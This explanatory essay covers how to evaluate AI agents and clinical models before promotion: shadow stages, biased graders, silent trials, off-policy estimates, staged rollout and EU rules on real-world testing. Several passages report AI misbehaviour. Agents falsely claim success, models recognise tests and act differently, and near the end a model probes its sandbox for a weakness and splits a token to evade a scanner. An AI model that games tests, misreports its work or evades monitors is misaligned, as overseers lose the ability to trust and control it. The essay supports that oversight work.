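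Suppose the agent settles 100 refund requests alone, and 12 of those customers have a broken lamp. It approves 8 of the 12 and refuses everyone else. The warehouse receives eight lamps, all broken, so the agent's record looks perfect, although it wrongly refused a third of the customers who deserved a refund. Some of those it wrongly refused may complain, but the firm can't assume that refused customers who don't complain had no case.

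The problem gets worse if the firm retrains the agent on these results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a loop in which a model's score determines who is accepted, and only accepted cases produce an outcome for the next round of training. An agent that wrongly refused every request from one country would never receive a returned lamp from there that could reveal the mistake.

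In a shadow stage, the clerks' decisions cause the same gap. The refund agent would approve 500 requests a day that the clerks refuse. These are the cases where the firm most needs to know who is right, but because the clerks refuse them, no lamps are returned.

Hospitals have a similar gap. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Only an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much, can confirm the disease, and doctors order one for only some patients. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the disease. If 30% of the patients who get a scan have the disease, 77% of the model's flags among them are correct. If the hospital then uses the model on everyone with an electrocardiogram,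 and 5% of them have the disease, only 30% of its flags are correct.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses two partial remedies. The first is to use differences between decision-makers. If requests are assigned to clerks at random, the lamps returned to lenient clerks show what stricter clerks are missing, but they give no evidence about requests that every clerk would refuse. The second is to have experts guess the missing outcomes and to report those cases separately. The guesses are imperfect, and the experts may share the clerks' mistakes.

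The refund firm could also approve a small random sample of the requests it would normally refuse. Approving twenty a day at $40 each would cost $800 a day, and warehouse staff could then inspect returned items that the firm would not normally receive. A court or a bank would find this much harder to justify, because a wrong approval can harm other people or leave the applicant with a debt.

### Staff who move towards the suggestion

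Doctors and clerks may defer to a program even when their own judgment would have been correct. *From Algorithm to Bedside* calls this *automation bias*, the usual term. Automation bias also inflates the agreement rate, as when the refund agent's rose from 95% to 97.5%. If staff would agree with an agent in 80% of cases without seeing its suggestion, and they adopt the suggestion in half of the rest, measured agreement is 90%.

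The agreement rate alone doesn't show how much of the agreement is independent. A rate of 90% could come from staff who independently agree with the system in 90% of cases and never give way to it, or from staff who independently agree in 60% and give way in three-quarters of the rest.

Rules that promote an agent only if people overrule it less often than a set limit, such as the one Shahid and colleagues sketch, have the same weakness, because the agent passes more easily the more staff defer to it. This remains true when staff must approve each action, especially if refusing takes more effort than accepting.

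The firm can measure the drift by asking staff, on a random tenth of cases, to record a decision before they see the suggestion and then letting them revise it. In the example, agreement would be 80% before they see the suggestion and 90% after. This procedure takes extra time, and staff who have worked with the agent for months may already have learned to decide as it does. It also doesn't show whether the revisions were mistakes, because a good suggestion can correct a clerk. To find out, the firm needs an outcome from another source, such as the warehouse's inspection.

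### Reports that the agent writes

An agent typically ends a task by reporting what it did. If the firm counts those reports as successes, the agent is grading itself.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' reports that they have finished a task with the state of the system afterwards. AppWorld, one of its tests, gives agents tasks in simulated personal apps and checks the apps' databases, so an agent's report can't affect the result. Among the agent designs that declare a task complete, 75.8% of failures were *false successes*, in which the agent wrongly claimed to have finished. Across models and tests, false-success rates ranged from 13% to 89%. They were higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed success after very little exploration.

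These are percentages of failed tasks, not of all reports. Suppose the refund agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks and reports success on 76 of the 100 failures. The log contains 976 reported successes, so the agent appears to succeed 97.6% of the time when its true rate is 90%. About 8% of its success reports are wrong.

Recent models had lower rates in a robot test. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to handle objects, then judged from camera images and sensor data whether they had succeeded. An independent program also checked each attempt, and the agents couldn't see its results. Three combinations of model and software made 75 attempts each and falsely claimed success on 3 of 20, 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 failed attempts.

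An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the agents it tested had no instruction or pressure to lie, and their context already contained the records that contradicted their claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims it covers as overstated success. In one case, an agent announced that all tasks were complete after two tests passed, but those tests covered less than it claimed, and its code skipped required database indexes under certain conditions.

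In a shadow stage, false answers from the gateway can make this worse. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order. Of six text-based agents run on altered tasks of this and other kinds, four declared completion in at least 99% of their runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The other two declared completion in only about 65% of their runs, but more than half of those had failed too. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

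The same situation arises if the refund firm's gateway returns "accepted" for a blocked payment. A careful agent checks the order, finds no payment and reports a problem, while a careless one reports success, so a firm that counts success reports would promote the careless agent.

The software around an agent can also write part of the record. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by one team of agents (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). In 25 of them, a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The published labels attributed 21 of these failures to other agents. The refund firm should record which program wrote each line of the log.

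### Graders related to the candidate

Firms often use one language model to grade another because it costs much less than human review. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) gives the cost of one set of quality scores as $77.81 using models and an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 using people. The risk is *self-preference*, in which a model grades its own outputs, or those of related models, too generously.

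A high grade for one's own work isn't necessarily a bias, because the work may be good and the judge may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a software test. Let O(J, G) be the share of requirements that model G failed but judge J marked as met. Their measure is

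self-preference ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G.

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with its own failures and those of unrelated models.

Twelve models each acted as author and judge. On programming problems, with 5,685 software tests, most had a ratio clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares fairly small error rates. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to notice. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, but zero in the easiest group. On simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so.

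On medical conversations, where many criteria are matters of opinion, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than expected from its grades for other models. The researchers had no correct answers for this test, so they used the majority verdict of five models. The Llama models showed no preference for themselves on this test, so the bias doesn't affect every model on every task.

Independent graders help only partly. On the simple instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different model families was at least as accurate as its members and reduced their self-preference, without eliminating it. The improvement came mainly from including good judges and, to a lesser extent, mixing families.

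A judge from another company can still be misled by what it reads. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that model judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion, even though agents write such messages when they falsely claim success. In AppWorld, long sequences of actions that read data but changed nothing also misled judges. A grader from any company avoids this mistake if it checks whether the $40 reached the customer.

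The evidence needed to catch an error is often already available. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run ended. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In their assessment, an independent judge who read this evidence could have caught 74% of all the errors. But they didn't rerun the tasks with such a judge, and a language model did the annotation without a human check, so the 74% figure is an estimate.

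### Candidates that recognise a test

A candidate may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose the refund agent mishandles 1 in 1,000 requests when it doesn't detect a test, but makes no errors when it does. If it recognises the shadow stage in 90% of cases, the firm will measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate it should expect after promotion.

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or supervision that the task doesn't mention. Over part of its training, one reasoning model went from writing that it was being tested for alignment in 2% of safety tests to doing so in about 21%. That part of the training was meant to improve its abilities and contained no safety tests. In conversations from actual use, the researchers confirmed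 metagaming in only about 1 in 10,000 of one sample and about 3 in 10,000 replies in another.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the same study, models that reasoned about how they would be graded often still did what the test was meant to catch. A model's written reasoning about the test increased during training when the researchers told it that a high score would prevent its release, but not when a low score would prevent it.

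In one test, the model's reasoning about oversight and its bad behaviour both almost disappeared after further training. The researchers don't yet know whether the model had better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing such thoughts down. An agent's written reasoning can therefore show that it recognised a test, but an agent may also recognise a test without writing that down.

Real requests make a shadow stage look less like a test to the system, as OpenAI's replayed conversations did. But the separation that protects customers can still reveal the test, because payments never appear in the order, customers never reply, and every call receives the same "accepted". Better simulations remove some of these clues but take more work.

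The firm can also keep checking after promotion. If it inspects a random sample of live cases without marking them in advance, the agent has no sign of which cases will be inspected. This catches only behaviour that a later inspection can detect, and only after the agent has acted. An agent could also behave well only because it assumes someone is watching, and behave differently wherever it believes nobody is.

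### Records outside the candidate's reach

The simplest protection is to have someone other than the agent record the outcome. The payment service can confirm whether money moved, and warehouse staff can check whether the lamp was broken. The staff should not know whether the agent or a clerk approved the refund, because knowing could influence their borderline judgments. These records arrive later than the agent's own report, and some outcomes, such as whether a customer felt fairly treated, require a survey.

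The firm should also freeze the agent's forecasts. Before the outcome is known, a separate program saves each forecast, with the time and the agent's version, where the agent can't change it. The firm fixes the scoring method at the same time, so nobody can later choose the measure on which the agent did best. The drawback is that even an obvious software fault stays in the record. The firm can correct the fault and start a new series, as OpenAI's researchers did with their replay forecasts, but it has to keep the old series too.

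Freezing a forecast and having an independent party measure the outcome do not prevent the forecast from changing that outcome. If a doctor reads a frozen warning and successfully treats the patient, an independent laboratory will correctly report that the patient is well, and the warning will count as a false alarm.

### Hidden holdouts and the objection to them

A hospital can measure a forecast's accuracy without the forecast's influence by hiding it for a random share of patients. Suppose it hides 100 of 1,000 septic-shock warnings, and about 40 of those 100 patients go into shock, compared with about 180 of the other 900. The model's precision under ordinary care is then about 0.40, and the difference between the groups shows that acting on the warnings halves the rate of shock, from about 40% to 20%.

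With 100 hidden cases, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. Halving its width would require 400 hidden cases.

The objection is that hiding a useful warning can harm the patient. In this example, 20 of the 100 patients go into shock but would have avoided it if their doctors had seen the warning. With 400 hidden cases, there would be 80 such patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that the concern grows once clinicians rely on the tool and it becomes part of standard care.

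One reply is that nobody knows at the start whether the advice is useful. In the radiotherapy example, patients whose doctors never saw the prediction would have been better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore consider the best test a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model and others don't. Randomising caregivers instead of patients helps keep the groups separate, since a doctor who sees warnings for some patients may learn to recognise similar signs in others.

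If the hospital can't give every ward the tool at once, some wards have to wait anyway, so choosing the order at random doesn't withhold the tool unnecessarily. The hospital can also set a rule for ending the trial early if one group does clearly better.

Both replies are weaker once a trial has shown a benefit. Without hidden cases, the hospital may not notice the model getting worse, which could harm many later patients. But it would have to weigh that risk against a known harm to the people in the holdout. It then seems more defensible to use hidden cases only where a missed warning does little damage, and to rely elsewhere on corrections such as the one by Ansari and colleagues, despite their assumptions. The choice is easier for the refund firm, because hiding a suggestion usually delays a clerk by a few minutes.

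Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials can also last several years, and that the model may be outdated by the end. An agent that gets a new version every month would need a test with outcomes that appear within days.

### The counterfactual oracle

A holdout measures a system's influence but doesn't remove the system's incentive to exert it. If training rewards every forecast that comes true, the system may learn to make forecasts that help make themselves come true. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed the *counterfactual oracle* to address this. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions, and this one is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

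It works like this:

1. The oracle writes its answer, which goes into a sealed store.
2. A random draw decides whether the answer stays hidden, with a probability of, say, 1%.
3. If it stays hidden, the operators wait for the outcome and score the answer for accuracy.
4. If it doesn't, people read the answer and use it, and the oracle receives a fixed score, whatever happens.

The reward is therefore

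reward = H × S(answer, outcome),

where H is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S measures accuracy. An answer can influence the world only when H is 0, and then the reward doesn't depend on the outcome. The oracle gains nothing from steering, so the best it can do is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

This works well for warnings. A doctor who wants to know what will happen to a patient without further action needs the kind of prediction the oracle is rewarded for. It is less useful when people need to know what will happen after they read the forecast. In the bridge example, the oracle would predict that 90% of drivers will cross, but only 18% would cross if they all read the forecast.

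Most answers also produce no score. If 1% are scored, the refund firm would get 100 scored answers from 10,000 requests, which may be enough, but a government that asks ten important questions a year would wait ten years on average for one scored answer. The method works only for questions whose outcomes become clear reasonably soon. And when the draw hides a useful warning, the patient goes without it, so the objection to holdouts applies here too.

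The hidden answer must have no effect. If staff can read it in a log, or if the oracle's other answers influence the same outcome, the incentive to steer that outcome can return. The rule also governs only the reward, so training may still produce a system that pursues other goals, and an answer that people do read can still mislead them.

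## What a stage without effects can and cannot show before promotion

The fullest published records of shadow stages come from hospitals. In one case, a silent trial revealed a fault that would have made a model useless in the clinic.

### A fault that the silent trial caught

Infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney due to poor drainage, often have ultrasound scans every few months for years. Many recover on their own, while others need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that was meant to predict from one scan which infants would need surgery. The aim was to spare some infants invasive tests and to operate sooner on others.

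The main measure was the AUC (also called AUROC), which shows how well the model's scores separate kidneys that needed surgery from those that didn't. The AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. From August to December 2020 the model ran silently on new patients, and the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The model flagged all 523 kidney scans, although only 136 showed kidneys that needed surgery.

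The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), more of the kidneys that needed surgery were on the right, and the images looked different. Telling the model each patient's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one raised the AUC only to 0.51. The file format mattered much more. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85.

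Joshi and colleagues say that reviewing differences between the populations before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. But comparing only the patients would have missed the main fault, so the team would also have had to compare the files.

The 0.85 is weak evidence that the repair worked in general, because the researchers had looked for the fault in the same data. They therefore retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans, in which the AUC was 0.91.

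Even that figure allows many false alarms. In the second trial, 75 scans showed kidneys that needed surgery. The model flagged about 73 of these (97%), but also about 293 of the other 636 (46%), so only about one flag in five was correct.

The choice of outcome also limits what the trial can show. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it, and they acknowledge that this depends on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgment. If surgeons tend to operate too late, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will repeat the delay. The silent trial therefore couldn't show whether earlier surgery would help infants, and that possible benefit was one reason for building the model.

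### What other silent trials report

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) covers studies from 2015 to 2025. Of the 891 articles the researchers found, 75 met their criteria. The great majority of these reported technical measures such as AUC and precision. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against the clinical truth at the hospital, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely.

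Hospital records contain errors, which can make an accurate model look worse than an inaccurate one. Suppose 100 patients have an infection but the record lists only 80 of them. A model that correctly flags all 100 will appear to have raised 20 false alarms, while one that flags only the 80 recorded cases will appear to have made no mistakes.

The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says that some studies reported "the bare minimum" and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Project CANAIRI, an international group, is developing guidance. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), by its members McCradden, London and colleagues, describes the shortage of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap.

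A more recent example comes from Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay for one to three days or longer. It was right in 88% of test cases. The hospital then ran it silently on 1,052 admissions in the first six months of 2024, and its accuracy fell to 77.6%. The paper calls the live results consistent with the earlier ones, which seems too favourable given the ten-point drop. The published rates imply that about 63% of the live stays were long, so a program that always predicted a long stay would have matched that percentage.

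#### Whether anyone checks that staff were blinded

Kwong and colleagues write that the clinical team was blinded and that a separate research team recorded the predictions, but they describe no check that this separation held. For the London deployment, Rigny and colleagues report monthly accuracy, precision, sensitivity and a score that combines the last two. None of these measures can show whether staff saw the predictions. If staff had seen "short stay" and planned the child's discharge around it, the model would have looked more accurate. The abstract of the 2026 review doesn't mention checks of blinding either, so it is unclear how many of the 75 studies made any.

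Some of the refund firm's checks would take little effort here too, such as planting marks in the predictions and measuring whether the record system slows down while the model runs. A hospital could also log everyone who opens the predictions and ask staff afterwards whether they had seen any.

### An accurate model that helps nobody

Even with perfect blinding, a silent trial measures only how well the outputs match what happens under the current process. It can't measure what would happen if doctors acted on those outputs.

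Suppose a model runs silently on 1,000 patients, and 100 of them develop kidney failure. The model flags 90 of these 100 and 90 of the other 900. It is right about 900 patients, so its accuracy is 90%. To find out whether the flags would help, the hospital would need to know what happens to the 180 flagged patients both when doctors act on the flag and when they don't:

| | Kidney failure if doctors act | No kidney failure if doctors act | Total |
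|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure if they don't act | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| No kidney failure if they don't act | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Here the flags make no difference to any patient, perhaps because the doctors were already giving these patients the only useful treatment or because no treatment exists. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the hospital still spends 30 hours checking them.

Suppose instead that early treatment would save half of the 90 patients in the top row. The row would then read 45 and 45, and the model would be very valuable. But a silent trial shows only the totals on the right, which are 90 and 90 in both cases.

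A less accurate model can also do more good. Suppose another model flags only 40 of the 100 patients who develop kidney failure, but doctors had overlooked most of those 40, and early treatment would save 20. A hospital that chose between the models based on their silent trials might reject the one that helps.

The benefit also depends on how staff respond. If doctors act on treatable and untreatable cases equally often, then roughly

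cases prevented = correct flags × share that doctors act on × share that acting prevents.

If 90 flags are correct, doctors act on 30% of them, and the treatment works half the time, the hospital prevents 13 or 14 cases. The silent trial measures only the number of correct flags, not how often doctors act on them or how often the treatment works.

Researchers can ask people how they expect to respond to a tool. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire from Kwong and colleagues, 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Staff and other testers needed less than a minute to get a prediction. Such findings help with the design of a tool, but they don't show whether surgeons would change a decision because of it. In London, a model outperformed a panel of six clinicians at predicting the length of stay for 50 patients. Rigny and colleagues tested a different task, showing intensive-care clinicians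 similar past patients in 25 cases. The clinicians rated the usefulness of these comparisons at only 4.2 out of 10, and at 4.4 two weeks later. Together, the results suggest that a hospital has to test usefulness separately from accuracy.

Few medical AI products have had such a test. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found 18 studies of how such systems are evaluated after development. These studies offered limited evidence from live use, and much of that evidence came from radiology.

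Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, counted 86 trials, of which 70 (81%) reported positive main results. Expecting the same of the untested products would be risky, because developers may choose their most promising systems for a trial, and positive results are easier to publish.

### Estimating effects from past decisions

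*Off-policy evaluation* is a method for estimating the effect of a candidate's decisions without letting it act. It relies on differences in how people in the live process decide. If some clerks approved requests that others would have refused, the records contain some evidence about both choices.

Suppose the refund firm has records of 1,000 similar doubtful requests. Clerks approved 200 of them (20%), and 60% of those customers bought something again within a year. Of the 800 customers whose requests the clerks refused, 40% did. Overall, 44% of the customers came back. The agent would approve 80% of such requests. To estimate what would happen under the agent, the firm gives each past case a weight:

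weight = probability that the agent takes the recorded action / probability that the clerks take it.

An approved request has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a refused one has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The estimated share of returning customers is then

(200 × 4 × 0.6 + 800 × 0.25 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.56.

The method predicts that 56% of customers would come back under the agent, compared with 44% under the clerks. An agreement rate cannot show this, because it counts every departure from the clerks' decisions as an error.

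The estimate depends on two assumptions. First, for each kind of request, the clerks must have at least occasionally taken any action that the agent would take. If they always refuse requests from one country, the records don't show what happens when such requests are approved, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Second, the records must include everything that influenced both the clerk's decision and the outcome. Suppose clerks tend to approve requests from customers who are friendly on the phone, and friendly customers are more likely to come back anyway. If the records don't include friendliness, the method will attribute an effect to the approval that it didn't have.

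Joshi and colleagues recommend off-policy evaluation, alongside silent trials, for choosing between medical models. They note that few developers know or use off-policy evaluation, and that its assumptions may fail in practice.

#### Why long sequences defeat it

When a case takes several steps, the weight for the whole case is the product of the weights for each step:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T,

where T is the number of steps. If the agent always chooses one particular action at each step, W is zero unless the clerk took every one of those actions. The estimate then rests entirely on the cases where the clerk happened to do everything the agent would have done. Suppose the clerk's action matches the agent's with the same probability at each step, whatever happened before. Of 10,000 recorded cases, the firm can expect to use this many:

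| Steps in a case | 98% match per step | 80% match per step | 50% match per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 8,171 | 1,074 | 10 |
| 50 | 3,642 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The method still works for a 50-step case if the agent behaves almost exactly like the clerks, but then the firm learns little from it. If the agent works differently, and perhaps better, the records soon contain no usable cases.

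Analysts can make the estimate less noisy by limiting the largest weights or by filling the gaps with a model of what customers would have done, but the estimate then depends on the limit or the model instead of on recorded outcomes. When the agent writes free text, no clerk has ever sent a customer exactly the same message, so the firm has to sort messages into types, such as "asks for a photo", and assume that all messages of a type have the same effect.

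Off-policy evaluation is most useful before the agent has acted, and for short sequences of decisions with few options. If it shows that a candidate would probably do harm, the firm can skip the trial.

### Promotion in small steps

To measure the effects of a long-running agent, the firm has to let it act on some cases. The firm should select these cases at random, because clerks may give the agent easy requests and the agent may avoid difficult ones.

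Suppose the agent settles a random 1% of requests, or 100 a day, and clerks settle the other 9,900, which serve as the comparison. Within 30 days, 5% of the clerks' customers complain, and the firm will accept a complaint rate at most two percentage points higher for the agent. Only an increase matters, so one side of an equivalence test is enough. If the agent is no worse than the clerks, the firm needs about 1,030 requests settled by the agent for a 90% chance of passing. Collecting them takes 11 days, and the firm then waits 30 days for complaints.

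This sample is much too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of the 1,030 refunds goes to the wrong account, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean 29 wrong payments a day if the agent settled every request. To lower this limit to one a day, the firm needs 30,000 requests without an error, which takes 300 days at 1% of traffic and 30 days at 10%. The firm could sensibly use the 1% stage to rule out common faults and the 10% stage to look for rarer ones.

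For medicine, Joshi and colleagues mention *adaptive* trials, which change as results arrive, but doubt that these can keep up with improvements in AI. They also suggest safe *micro-randomisation*, in which a random draw at each decision determines whether the system takes part. This gives more data per patient or customer. But if an agent has a memory, its action at one decision may influence the next, so the draws are no longer separate experiments.

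#### Reversible actions and separate permissions

The agent should begin with actions that the firm can undo, and it should need a separate permission for each type. A thousand correct refunds of $40 say very little about whether the agent can be trusted to close accounts. At the refund firm, the permissions might begin like this:

| Action | How far the firm can undo it | First permission |
|---|---|---|
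| Approve a refund of up to $50, paid after 24 hours | Completely for a day; afterwards only if the customer returns the money | Agent alone, for 1% of requests |
| Refuse a refund | The firm can pay later, if the customer hasn't given up | A clerk confirms |
| Send a message | Not at all; the firm can only send a correction | Agent alone, with approved wording |
| Close an account | The firm can reopen it, but may have lost the customer | None |

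The 24-hour delay lets a clerk cancel a refund that would otherwise be hard to reverse. It also makes customers wait, so the firm has to decide whether the additional safety is worth the wait. Refusing a refund is hard to undo once the customer has given up, even though it looks like the cautious choice for an untested agent.

Granting permissions separately doesn't protect against harmful combinations. Suppose the agent may change a delivery address and send a replacement lamp. Each action is harmless alone, but together they let anyone who deceives the agent have lamps sent to a new address. The firm should therefore test each new permission together with those the agent already has.

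#### What stays protected

Non-interference still applies after promotion, but to fewer outcomes. In the 100 requests it handles each day, the agent is permitted to affect whether the customer gets a refund and how quickly, but not the customer's account, address or later requests. It may not affect anything about the other 9,900 requests.

The firm has to make one exception, for shorter waiting times. An agent that settles 1% of requests saves the clerks about 1.4 hours of work a day, and at 20% it saves them 29 hours, so the remaining customers get faster answers. The firm can accept this by limiting only increases in waiting time, but it should record the change. Otherwise it might credit the agent for better decisions that came from the clerks having more time.

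### Moving back

The firm should decide in advance what will send the agent back to the shadow stage, and who can order it. Some events, such as a payment to the wrong account, should trigger the return at once, while others, such as a rise in complaints, need a statistical rule. If the firm tests each day's complaints at the usual 5% level, a harmless agent has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. At the 0.1% level, the chance is about 3%, but a moderate rise in complaints will take longer to detect.

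It seems reasonable to require less evidence for moving a system back to an earlier stage than for promoting it. A mistaken move back takes up some days of clerks' work, whereas a missed fault can harm customers for as long as it lasts.

Moving back also requires enough people to take over. Clerks need 144 hours of work to handle a day's 10,000 requests. If the firm promotes the agent fully and keeps only five clerks, who work 40 hours a day between them, they can handle about 2,800. The firm could still switch the agent off, but more than 7,000 customers a day would get no answer. To keep this option, the firm has to retain enough trained staff or arrange for them to return quickly.

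#### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI described such a return in July 2026. The company had given some employees monitored access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model behaved in ways that tests before its internal release hadn't caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their *sandbox*, the closed-off environment they ran in, but this one often kept trying. Before it published its result from the NanoGPT contest, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox and found one.

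In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them only when the program ran. An approval system that checked actions one at a time might have passed each step. The refund firm's separate permissions have the same weakness.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then inspect what the model did and let it continue if the alarm was false.

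To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged those they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The case supports limited release as a way to find faults that earlier tests miss, but the evidence for restoring access is weaker. OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay and no criteria set in advance, and it judged the severity of the remaining failures itself. The replayed situations all came from known failures, so they couldn't show how the safeguards would handle new ones. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, partly because of chance. A run without a violation therefore doesn't prove that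 the safeguards prevented one. Since restoring access, OpenAI has continued to adjust the safeguards to interrupt users less often, so the system in use is no longer exactly the one it replayed.

### Reversibility in Article 60 of the EU AI Act

European law also distinguishes laboratory tests from tests that may affect people. The EU AI Act exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8), as reproduced in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws). Article 60 sets the conditions for real-world tests of high-risk systems outside *regulatory sandboxes*, which are test programmes that an authority supervises.

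One condition for real-world testing under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, in paragraph 4(k), is that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded". This wording is from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, a law firm's copy of the 2024 text. The EU's July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, leave the condition unchanged. Article 60 had covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and the amendments extend it to also cover products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices.

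The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August. The main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Reversibility is a weaker requirement than non-interference. Suppose a bank tests a system that scores loan applicants, and refuses one applicant a loan because of her low score. A week later an employee overrules the system and grants the loan, but she has already lost the flat she wanted to buy. The bank has reversed the decision, so the test may comply with Article 60, depending on how strictly courts read "effectively". Non-interference would require that the test affect neither her chance of getting the loan nor how quickly she got it.

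A silent trial easily meets the condition, because staff can disregard a score they never see. But the condition covers only predictions, recommendations and decisions. If the system slows down the bank's software, an applicant can lose the flat even though there is no output to reverse.

For products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles and aircraft, the EU has added Article 60a, which lets member states permit real-world tests under their own frameworks. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems*, these frameworks must include the conditions in paragraph 4(d) to (j) of Article 60, but need not include the one on reversing and disregarding outputs. This omission may be unavoidable, since some outputs, such as a car's braking, can't be reversed. The frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental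 rights, and the tests must comply with the laws for the product concerned.

Article 60 also generally requires participants to consent to the test and lets them withdraw at any time. Consent protects them in a way that non-interference doesn't, because a system can leave someone's treatment unchanged and still process their data against their wishes. Requiring consent can also weaken the evidence, since people who refuse or withdraw may differ from those who stay.

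The Act comes closest to requiring non-interference in police tests that it allows without consent. It waives consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people concerned. This rule would protect those people, but it still permits effects that benefit them, and these could distort the record on which the police decide whether to use the system.
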